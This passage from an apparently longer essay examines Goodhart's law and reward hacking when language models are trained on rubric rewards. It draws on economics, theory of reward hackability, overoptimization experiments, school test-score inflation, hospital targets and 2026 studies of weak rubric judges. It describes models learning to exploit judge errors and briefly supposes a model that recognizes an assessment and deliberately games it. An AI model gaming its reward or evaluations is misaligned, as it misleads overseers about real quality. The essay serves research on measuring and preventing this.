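| Regressional | High scores partly reflect noise | Construct-irrelevant variance, in a mild form |
| Extremal | Optimization leads to unusual cases where the old relationship fails | Either one; often underrepresentation |
| Causal | Acting on the measure removes the reason it tracked the goal | Neither beforehand; the action creates irrelevant variance |
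| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | Neither; it can exploit both |

In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Someone who picks the highest scores therefore picks good luck along with quality. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the disappointment. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

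$$\text{expected quality above average} = \text{score above average} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

With a variance of 3 for quality and 1 for noise, a reply that scores 4 points above average should be about 3 points above average in quality. Expected quality still rises with the score, though by less than the score does, so noise of this kind could not produce the fall in the fence example.

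An indicator can fail more severely when its errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a case considered in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, most of the very highest scores come from errors, and among them higher scores go with lower quality.

A model also can't learn random noise, whereas it can learn to add the warnings in the fence example. A judge's random mistakes average out over many replies, so they don't push the model in a consistent direction. If the judge reliably overrates warnings, training keeps pushing the model towards them. Random mistakes can still mislead a developer who picks the best-scoring of several finished models.

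Extremal failure fits the fence example well. All the untrained replies have $x=y$ and $z=0$, and score and quality are perfectly related among them, but the highest-scoring reply lies far outside that group. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. Someone may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can record. A rubric that omits the quarrel is too simple, because the omission makes no difference until $y$ falls behind $x$. Credit for warnings would also cause an extremal failure, so the category describes where a score fails but not what is wrong with it, which Messick's threats describe.

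The helpline number in the earlier rubric is an example of causal failure. Replies that included one tended to be careful until training rewarded including it. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point with a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking skills, which weakens the relationship between their marks on two tests. There may be no visible flaw before training, since the helpline number might have tracked care perfectly. This variant is therefore closest to what Messick called the consequential aspect of validity, because using the score creates the irrelevant variance.

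The adversarial case requires a second party with its own goals. In colonial India, the story goes, British officials paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Campbell's law closest to this variant because it is about people who corrupt the measure. The fence example is not adversarial, since a training algorithm has no goals. A trained model would be adversarial if it recognized an assessment and deliberately aimed at the score. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were too weak for such strategies, but that their results might stop holding if later systems were capable of them.

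### Paying for part of a job

Economists studied the problem of the missing criterion long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could concentrate on the basic skills being tested.

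In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants several things done but can measure only some of them. The employee divides effort among the tasks, and the burden of working depends only on the total effort. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the employee will do some work without a bonus, because not all work is unpleasant.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is courteous and attentive to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless even if it is finished on time. They prove that the best contract of this form contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. With a bonus, only the time he spends on punctuality earns him extra money, so he neglects detail completely.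 With a penalty for punctuality, he neglects punctuality instead. With a flat wage, he works a comfortable number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the owner can ask for a sensible mixture.

The fence example is less severe because a reply that ignores the quarrel still has some value. If quality were $\sqrt{xy}$, so that each activity was worthless without the other, the same training would reduce it from 4.5 to zero.

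Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for less extreme cases. Suppose the employer can measure one task without error and cannot measure the other at all. As long as the employee does some of both, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha = b_1 - b_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The term $c_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $c_{22}$ is how fast the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises as effort on it increases. When the tasks compete, $c_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, sometimes negative. When effort on one makes the other easier, $c_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is larger than if the measured task stood alone.

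So a gap in a rubric is most dangerous when the missing quality competes with something the rubric rewards. A rubric for the fence reply could probably omit clear writing without much harm, because it's hard to talk someone out of violence in muddled sentences. But if the reply's length is limited, the rubric couldn't safely omit whether it addresses the quarrel. Warnings also fit the economic model, since Holmstrom and Milgrom allow employees to influence the measure in ways the employer doesn't want, such as by manipulating accounts.

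The flat wage has no exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, because a model would learn nothing from a reward that was the same for every reply. The nearest equivalent is to leave the score out of training and rely on what the model has already learned from examples of good replies. This is feasible, but it gives up any improvement that training on the score could have brought.

### When a score is safe to maximize

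It would be useful to know which imperfect scores a developer can maximize without risk. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict answer. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, for what to do in each situation. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

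$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

$J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy is hackable if $J$ under the proxy and $J$ under the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it cannot lower the true reward. The fence rubric is hackable because it and the true reward rank the untrained and trained replies in opposite orders.

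Skalse and colleagues' main illustration is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their true values. They conclude that omissions can be harmless when the missing items together matter no more than any single item in the score. However, apparently minor changes can make a proxy hackable. If a proxy rewards all three rooms equally, it is not hackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but it is when the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

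All of this holds only if the robot never acts at random. If it does, the safe proxy that omits the kitchen can rank two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A policy that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

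Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If policies can involve chance, and the set of available policies includes every small variation on at least one of them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Chance lets a policy trade a little of one outcome for a little of another, so any difference in how the two rewards weigh those outcomes makes them rank some policies differently. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum, or only almost deterministic policies, are considered. If the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically, some unhackable proxy always exists that doesn't just copy the true ranking, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a developer's own proxy will be unhackable.

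The more pessimistic result may not strictly apply to language models, though it seems the relevant one because they choose words partly by chance and training adjusts the probabilities gradually. A length limit satisfies the theorem's assumption that there are finitely many situations and actions. But even a very large model has far fewer adjustable parameters than possible replies, so it can't produce every small variation in their probabilities. For infinite sets of policies with such gaps, Skalse and colleagues show that a safe proxy exists only in some cases.

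A more practical limitation is that the definition counts every possible disagreement, including ones that training would never encounter. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would rank that achievement badly. They note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

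### Better first, then worse

The theorem does not specify how much optimization it takes to do harm. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to measure this in 2022. They needed far more quality judgements than they could afford from people, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then used each small model as the proxy reward for a language model from the GPT-3 series.

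They applied the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. They measured how far the optimized model had moved from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to replies. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

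$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much each step away from the starting model improves quality at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly that benefit wears off. According to the formulas, quality under best-of-*n* sampling peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

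Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline set in more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of that decline to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They also tried penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution. In their setup, this had much the same effect on gold scores as stopping early.

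These experiments used models that are now very old, and the gold standard was itself a model, so they could not detect errors that the two reward models shared or a gap between the gold model's preferences and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the shape of the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 study as its closest predecessor, but notes that the earlier study found no clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the result.

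The early rise matters as much as the fall. The fence example has no rise because the untrained reply already uses its 900 words perfectly. Suppose instead that it contains 100 words of dissuasion, 100 words about the quarrel and 700 words of waffle. Training might then go like this:

| Stage | Dissuasion | Quarrel | Warnings | Waffle | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
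| Dissuasion replaces waffle | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.83 | 2.83 |
| Dissuasion replaces help with the quarrel | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Warnings replace half the dissuasion | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.12 | 4.24 |

Quality nearly doubles before it falls, and even the last reply is slightly better than the untrained one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition of hackability by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if maximizing it gives a worse result than the reference policy. If the untrained model is the reference, this proxy is not hackable, because the last reply has a quality of 2.12 and the untrained one has 2.00. Skalse and colleagues would still call it hackable, because it gives the last reply a higher score than the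 much better one in the second row. A developer needs Laidlaw and colleagues' looser definition to decide whether to train at all, and the stricter one to decide when to stop.

The order of the stages is an assumption, and only the final row follows from the formulas. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, so a model that doesn't write warnings at first may improve for a long time before it starts. But the first few words of warning earn more reward than the same number of words on anything else, so a model that writes some warnings early on might skip that improvement.

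Light optimization also tends to lower quality less for each point of score gained. In the original example, moving the first 100 words from the quarrel to warnings raises the score by 1.00 and lowers quality by 0.25, while moving the last 100 raises the score by only 0.25 and lowers quality by 1.00. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting either the optimization or the set of policies. They noted in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

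A developer can't use the score to decide when to stop optimizing, because it rises at every stage in the table. The distance from the starting model is a better guide, but only after someone has estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with a more trusted measure of quality. Rubric rewards would need their own estimates. A safe distance for one optimization method also doesn't carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further than best-of-*n* sampling for a similar amount of improvement, and that it also moved the model further before quality began to decline.

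## What happened to test scores and public-service targets

Developers, school inspectors and health ministers all need a second, more trusted measure to tell when a rising score no longer reflects real improvement. Public bodies pressured people to raise scores long before anyone trained a language model, and in a few cases researchers had another measure to check those scores against.

### Campbell's own cases

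Campbell spoke of two "pessimistic laws", one about the indicator and one about the work it monitors. He illustrated both with police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, an example he took from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. A force under pressure could inflate its rate, and so corrupt the indicator, by failing to record complaints or by recording them only after solving them. Nobody could easily check, because there was no other record. Plea bargaining distorted the police work itself. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which the police could then count as solved. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The practice raised the clearance rate and gave the lightest punishment to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

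Replacing the indicator didn't necessarily help. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff rushed interviews. When the office counted job placements instead, the staff concentrated on the people easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

Campbell's clearest case from education is an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but Campbell noted that experts were still debating whether contractors could tutor children on similar questions from other tests.

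He also reported rumours of subtler tricks, such as admitting only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of them would have scored low through bad luck, so the group's average would rise on a second test even if nobody taught them anything. This trick deliberately exploits the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Campbell picked these cases because they fitted his law, and he did not count the indicators that had survived heavy use. He did name one that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, the American cost-of-living index. It fits his law poorly, because earlier in the same passage he lists it among the numbers that had become a regular part of political decisions. He also cited research on President Nixon's crackdown on crime, including an early version of *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), a study of Washington, DC. He concluded that the crackdown mainly affected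 the crime statistics, since police left crimes out or recorded them as less serious.

### Giving the old test again

In *Learning From Research on Test Based Accountability*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz compares a test to an opinion poll. Before Colombia's 2010 presidential election, a poll of 2,000 people put one candidate on 61.6%, and he won 69.1%. Those 2,000 people's votes mattered to the pollsters only as a guide to how everyone else would vote. If a campaign had obtained their names and courted only them, the poll would have become useless. A mathematics test likewise samples a few dozen questions from a large subject, and if a teacher prepares pupils for those questions alone, their scores no longer show how well they know the rest.

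Scores are inflated when they rise more than pupils' learning does. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should also do better on other mathematics tests. Researchers therefore compare the results with those from a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for, often called an audit test.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied test scores in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, and from 1987 it used a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The results are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade. An average third-grader would score about 3.7 at the time of year when the district tested.

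| Year and test | Mathematics score of the median school |
|---|---|
| 1986, Test C, the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987, Test B, newly introduced | 3.7 |
| 1990, Test B, after four years of use | 4.3 |
| 1990, Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83, or 3.7 on up-to-date norms |

Pupils scored well above average when their teachers had prepared them for a test and about average when they took one without preparation. Part of the fall in 1987 came from Test B's newer, harder norms, but the two 1990 results are comparable once Test C is also adjusted to newer norms. The gap between them is six months of schooling. It was a year or more in five of the 36 schools, and over three years in one.

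To check whether pupils had failed to try on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions. The scores were within a month of those on the real test. The researchers acknowledge that recent practice could have hidden some loss of effort, but it would have had to raise scores by almost exactly as much as the lower effort reduced them.

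Pupils did just as well on the parallel form, which had new questions of the familiar kind, so teachers had probably prepared them for that style of test rather than drilled them on the exact questions. The HealthBench questions that Gunjal and colleagues set aside for testing are like a parallel form, so they would also miss inflation that comes from preparing for a style of test.

Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used different kinds of questions, some open-ended. They used results from two other districts to adjust for the new test's extra difficulty. Pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on Test B.

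In reading, the median school did about as well on the old test in 1990 as on the current one. But the median reading score on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, a critical essay, calls the evidence for score inflation scanty and criticizes this study for naming neither the district nor the tests. That criticism is fair, because nobody else can check the results. The researchers had promised confidentiality because taking part was politically risky, and another district withdrew weeks before testing was due to start there.

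### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Later studies compared public results, usually with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. This federal programme tests a sample of pupils in each participating state. Each pupil answers only a fraction of the questions, and no pupil or school gets a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

Kentucky introduced a test in the early 1990s based on its own standards for what pupils should learn. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the test rose by 0.76 standard deviations, according to Koretz's figures, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the top quarter. The state's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP fell by 0.03 standard deviations. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports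 a survey in which Kentucky teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Koretz used Kentucky to argue in Education Week (2008) that scores can inflate even on a test closely matched to the curriculum, which many reformers had hoped would be safe to teach to. Scores on such a test will still inflate if teachers neglect important material that isn't on it, and a test with predictable content and style makes this easier.

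But Kentucky's pupils did improve later. Their average on the national reading test rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. The state had also excluded more pupils from the sample, 8.9% against 3.9%, which alone could have raised the average. Wise used the excluded pupils' state test results to estimate their effect on the average, and *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the gain remained after this adjustment. At the conversion rate implied by Koretz's figures, the gain was roughly 0.18 standard deviations over four years, much smaller than the gain the state test had shown in two.

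Texas also had a mixture of real and inflated gains. Its pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations from 1994 to 1998, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on the national test, clearly more than the country as a whole, so the improvement was real, though smaller than the state scores suggested.

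Score inflation also changed comparisons between groups. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils was about half as large on the state test as on the national one. It was shrinking on the state test but growing slightly on the national one. Klein and colleagues suspected that schools with many poor and minority pupils did more test preparation, but they had not studied the causes. Some pupils had also reached the top of the state test's scale, which would narrow the gap artificially.

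A smaller study in 20 Texas schools suggests how misleading school rankings can become. About 2,000 fifth-graders took the state test and, a few weeks later, three other tests. Among individual pupils, the state mathematics test correlated moderately with a different mathematics test, at 0.46. Correlations normally get stronger when researchers compare school averages, because individual luck cancels out, and the correlations among the three other tests did get stronger. But the correlation between the two mathematics tests fell to 0.02, so a school's rank on the state test would not have helped predict its rank on the other. Klein and colleagues warn that the schools were few and not representative, so this result justifies more audits but little else.

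Chicago officials put 71 elementary schools on academic probation in 1996–97, and scores on the district's test then rose substantially. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* points out that a change in the city's population could produce such a rise. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, therefore compared Chicago with other large Midwestern districts. He attributed the gains largely to pupils learning skills specific to the test and trying harder, and found no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam.

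Differences in effort complicate every comparison between a test that counts and an audit test. Klein and colleagues argue that low effort on the national audit test shouldn't matter, because it would be about equally low every year. But if pupils try harder each year on the test that counts, its scores will rise faster than the audit test's even if no one teaches to the test. The pupils may know no more than before, so the gain would still be misleading as a sign of learning, but the remedy would be different.

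### Four ways to raise a score

In 2001 Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, classified kinds of test preparation by their likely effects on the validity of gains. Koretz's later and shorter list has three sources of inflation, which he contrasts with teaching that pupils can use elsewhere. They fit Messick's two threats fairly well:

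| How the score rises | Example | Validity threat |
|---|---|---|
| Real learning | Pupils learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before | None |
| Reallocation | Teachers concentrate on topics that the test emphasises and neglect others that matter | Construct underrepresentation |
| Coaching | Pupils learn tricks that depend on how the questions are written | Construct-irrelevant variance |
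| Cheating | Contractors teach the answers, as in Texarkana | Construct-irrelevant variance, in an extreme form |

One of Koretz's slides shows how a school could plan reallocation. A high-school mathematics department in Massachusetts matched past test questions to the seven sections of an algebra chapter and found questions for only two. Teachers who dropped the other five would probably not lower their pupils' scores, though the pupils would know less algebra. In the fence example, help with the quarrel disappears for the same reason.

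As an example of coaching, he quotes a commercial guide to the state's test. It explains Pythagoras' theorem and then gives two common sets of sides for right-angled triangles, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, along with their multiples. Because test-writers like whole numbers, a pupil who memorises these can answer many test questions without using the theorem, but will be stuck on a triangle with short sides of 2 and 3.

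The line between coaching and cheating is blurry. One review sheet asked how much each member of a band must raise if the total is $12,000, and the test asked how much each cheerleader must pay if the total is $420. Koretz labels this coaching, then adds "cheating?" in brackets. Some coaching makes scores more valid. For example, an hour's practice with a confusing answer sheet can stop a pupil from losing marks because of the sheet, a problem Messick called irrelevant difficulty.

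Jacob found that Chicago's teachers moved time away from science and social studies, which carried low stakes. This doesn't inflate reading scores, because nobody uses them to measure knowledge of science. If the extra hours taught children to read, their reading scores would be accurate, but their education would still be narrower. The process can therefore be distorted while the indicator stays sound. The reverse happens when the model adds warnings and leaves the rest of its reply unchanged.

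Teachers in Chicago also placed more children in special education and made more repeat a year. Holding back weak pupils raises the average in each grade without anyone learning more, because the pupils in each grade are then older or stronger. Koretz's three headings don't cover this well, because it changes which pupils are measured rather than how they perform.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

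In the English health service, researchers could measure more than the target. From 2001 the government gave hospitals public star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of failing hospitals risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

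Bevan and Hood also described a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four-hour clock would not start. Some ambulance services altered their records to make it appear that they had reached urgent calls within the required eight minutes. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients were estimated to have lost some sight as a result. In Koretz's terms, altering the records is cheating, and what the Bristol managers did is a severe case of reallocation. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

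Economists later checked how the targets had affected patients. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had not adopted the same regime, and concluded in 2010 that the targets had cut waits for planned treatment without evident harm to patients' health. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the four-hour emergency target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. The target also led doctors to admit more patients to hospital, which added some cost. Deaths are a good audit measure because hospitals can't easily hide them and they weren't part of the target.

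A target can distort behaviour and still do a lot of good. The waiting-time target probably did good partly because a short wait is part of what patients want, whereas a correct answer on a reading test matters mainly as a sign of how well a pupil reads. A model's refusal is more like the test answer, because users don't want refusals for their own sake, even when a refusal is the right reply.

### From teachers to training algorithms

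The evidence from human institutions supports a weaker version of Campbell's law than his wording suggests. Indicators under pressure often become inflated, sometimes severely, but real improvement often occurs too. Campbell also claimed that the damage grows as an indicator is used more, but Koretz reports only limited evidence that higher stakes produce stronger responses. Teachers may respond even without concrete penalties. Koretz told Tes, a British education magazine, that it is enough for teachers to think test scores are what will matter for them.

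That explanation fits the developer's staff, who choose the rubric and report the results, but not the training algorithm. Teachers also have to guess what next year's test will contain, and they see the results long after the lessons. Training involves neither the guesswork nor the long delay, because the algorithm uses the score for each reply to update the model directly.

These differences suggest that inflation could be greater in models than in schools, but don't establish that it is. Teachers can also do things that training can't easily do, such as altering answer sheets or sending weak pupils home on test day.

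Experiments on models can also rule out other explanations much more easily. Koretz and colleagues had to consider whether pupils were bored, had benefited from practice, or came from different kinds of families than the pupils of four years earlier. A fixed copy of a model can take a hundred tests without learning from any of them. Developers can also vary the amount of training to see whether more pressure does more damage, as Gao and colleagues did, a question that school researchers have hardly been able to study.

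An equivalent of the audit test is harder to find for AI models. NAEP is useful because a national panel of experts agreed on what pupils should know, and because it had no stakes for teachers. A second judge can serve as the audit for a model, but nobody has an equally accepted test of harmlessness. If the developer builds one and then chooses models by their scores on it, that test will be subject to the same corrupting pressure.

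## Experiments that train models on rubrics

In an experiment, researchers can protect an audit test from that pressure by keeping its scores out of the training algorithm. Two studies from 2026 did this while training language models on rubrics, and in both, the training score often kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. The rubrics covered medical questions, scientific questions and instruction following, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmlessness. Earlier work had found that models trained on rubrics improve considerably.

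### The case for rubric rewards

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic. Most medical questions can't be checked this way, and one common substitute is to ask a judge model for an overall mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with rubrics by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both ways. On HealthBench, the rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms. In their most successful method, the judge read the rubric and gave a single mark, rather than the score being a sum of weights.

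Training on HealthBench's own prompts led to a score of 23.9% when the reward was a judge's overall mark, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 35.9% when the reward came from rubrics. Rubrics also helped judges tell a good answer from a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the good answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

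GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, which weakens the HealthBench result. If it overrates certain kinds of answer, training would teach the model to produce them, and the test would then score them too highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a better check because it has an answer key. The rubric-trained model did better there too, by up to 7% in relative terms, so at least some of what it learned didn't depend on a judge's preferences. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes later supporting evidence, including a study in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

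### One judge to train, three to check

Gunjal and two others from that study, all at the AI data company Scale AI, then joined Mahmoud and colleagues in a more severe test of the method. They trained another version of the same small model in four runs, two on about 12,500 medical questions and two on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The two runs in each subject differed only in the model that gave the rewards, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

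Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps. They applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, so any gap between their scores and the judge's had to come from the judging.

To follow that gap, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the model had just learned to get credit for:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three checkers reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

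If the training judge now credits ten equally weighted criteria that it rejected 25 steps ago, and all three checkers reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that only two checkers reject doesn't count, so the rate probably understates how much exploitation occurs.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
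| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the checkers unanimously judged about two-thirds of the newly credited material to be absent from the answers. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points in larger models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The measure may exaggerate the rise because it counts a criterion as new each time the judge accepts it again after rejecting it. Borderline criteria that flip between checks could make up more of the new credits late in training, when less real progress remains. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the weak judge's total reward also diverged substantially from the checkers' total.

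The rate also describes only new credits, and the answers did improve by the checkers' standard. In the medical run with the weak judge, the checkers' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models in 2022. Mahmoud and colleagues write in their abstract that gains under weak judges "do not transfer" to the checkers. That seems too strong, since a fair part of the gains did transfer.

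HealthBench gives a further check. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, graded both medical runs on 1,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Training step | Trained with the weak judge | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaks at step 200 and then declines. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the decline erases 25% of the gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. With the strong judge, the score levels off after step 350, although they describe it in the main text as improving to the end. Both models finish well above their starting scores. This is stronger evidence for rubric rewards than the earlier HealthBench result, because here the grader and the training judge were different models.

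### How the judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and all three checkers refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences. Three kinds of error came up about equally often, illustrated here with invented answers:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion asks for advice to see a doctor and the reason for it. The answer gives the advice without the reason, and the judge accepts it.
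- **Implied content (35%).** The criterion asks for a warning not to drive. The answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness, and the judge fills in the rest.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The answer talks about blood changes in pregnancy, and the judge accepts the general topic.

Every judge had instructions to reject a criterion unless the answer met all of it, so giving partial credit was an error. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from the weaknesses of one model. It could also mean that GPT-5.4, which described every case, tends to report the same few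 faults regardless of the judge.

The checkers agreed with human experts about as well as the strong judge did, and better than the weak judge. Medical and science experts had graded other models' answers, giving about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. On a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally, the checkers scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So when the checkers reject a fifth of the strong judge's new credits, they may sometimes be wrong.

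The weak judge was only a few points behind on these ordinary answers, but did far worse once a model had trained against it. A developer who tested both judges before training might reasonably have picked the cheaper one.

### A warning sign inside the model

Paying three leading models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to a question. Then they calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

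$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question and rubric})\big]$$

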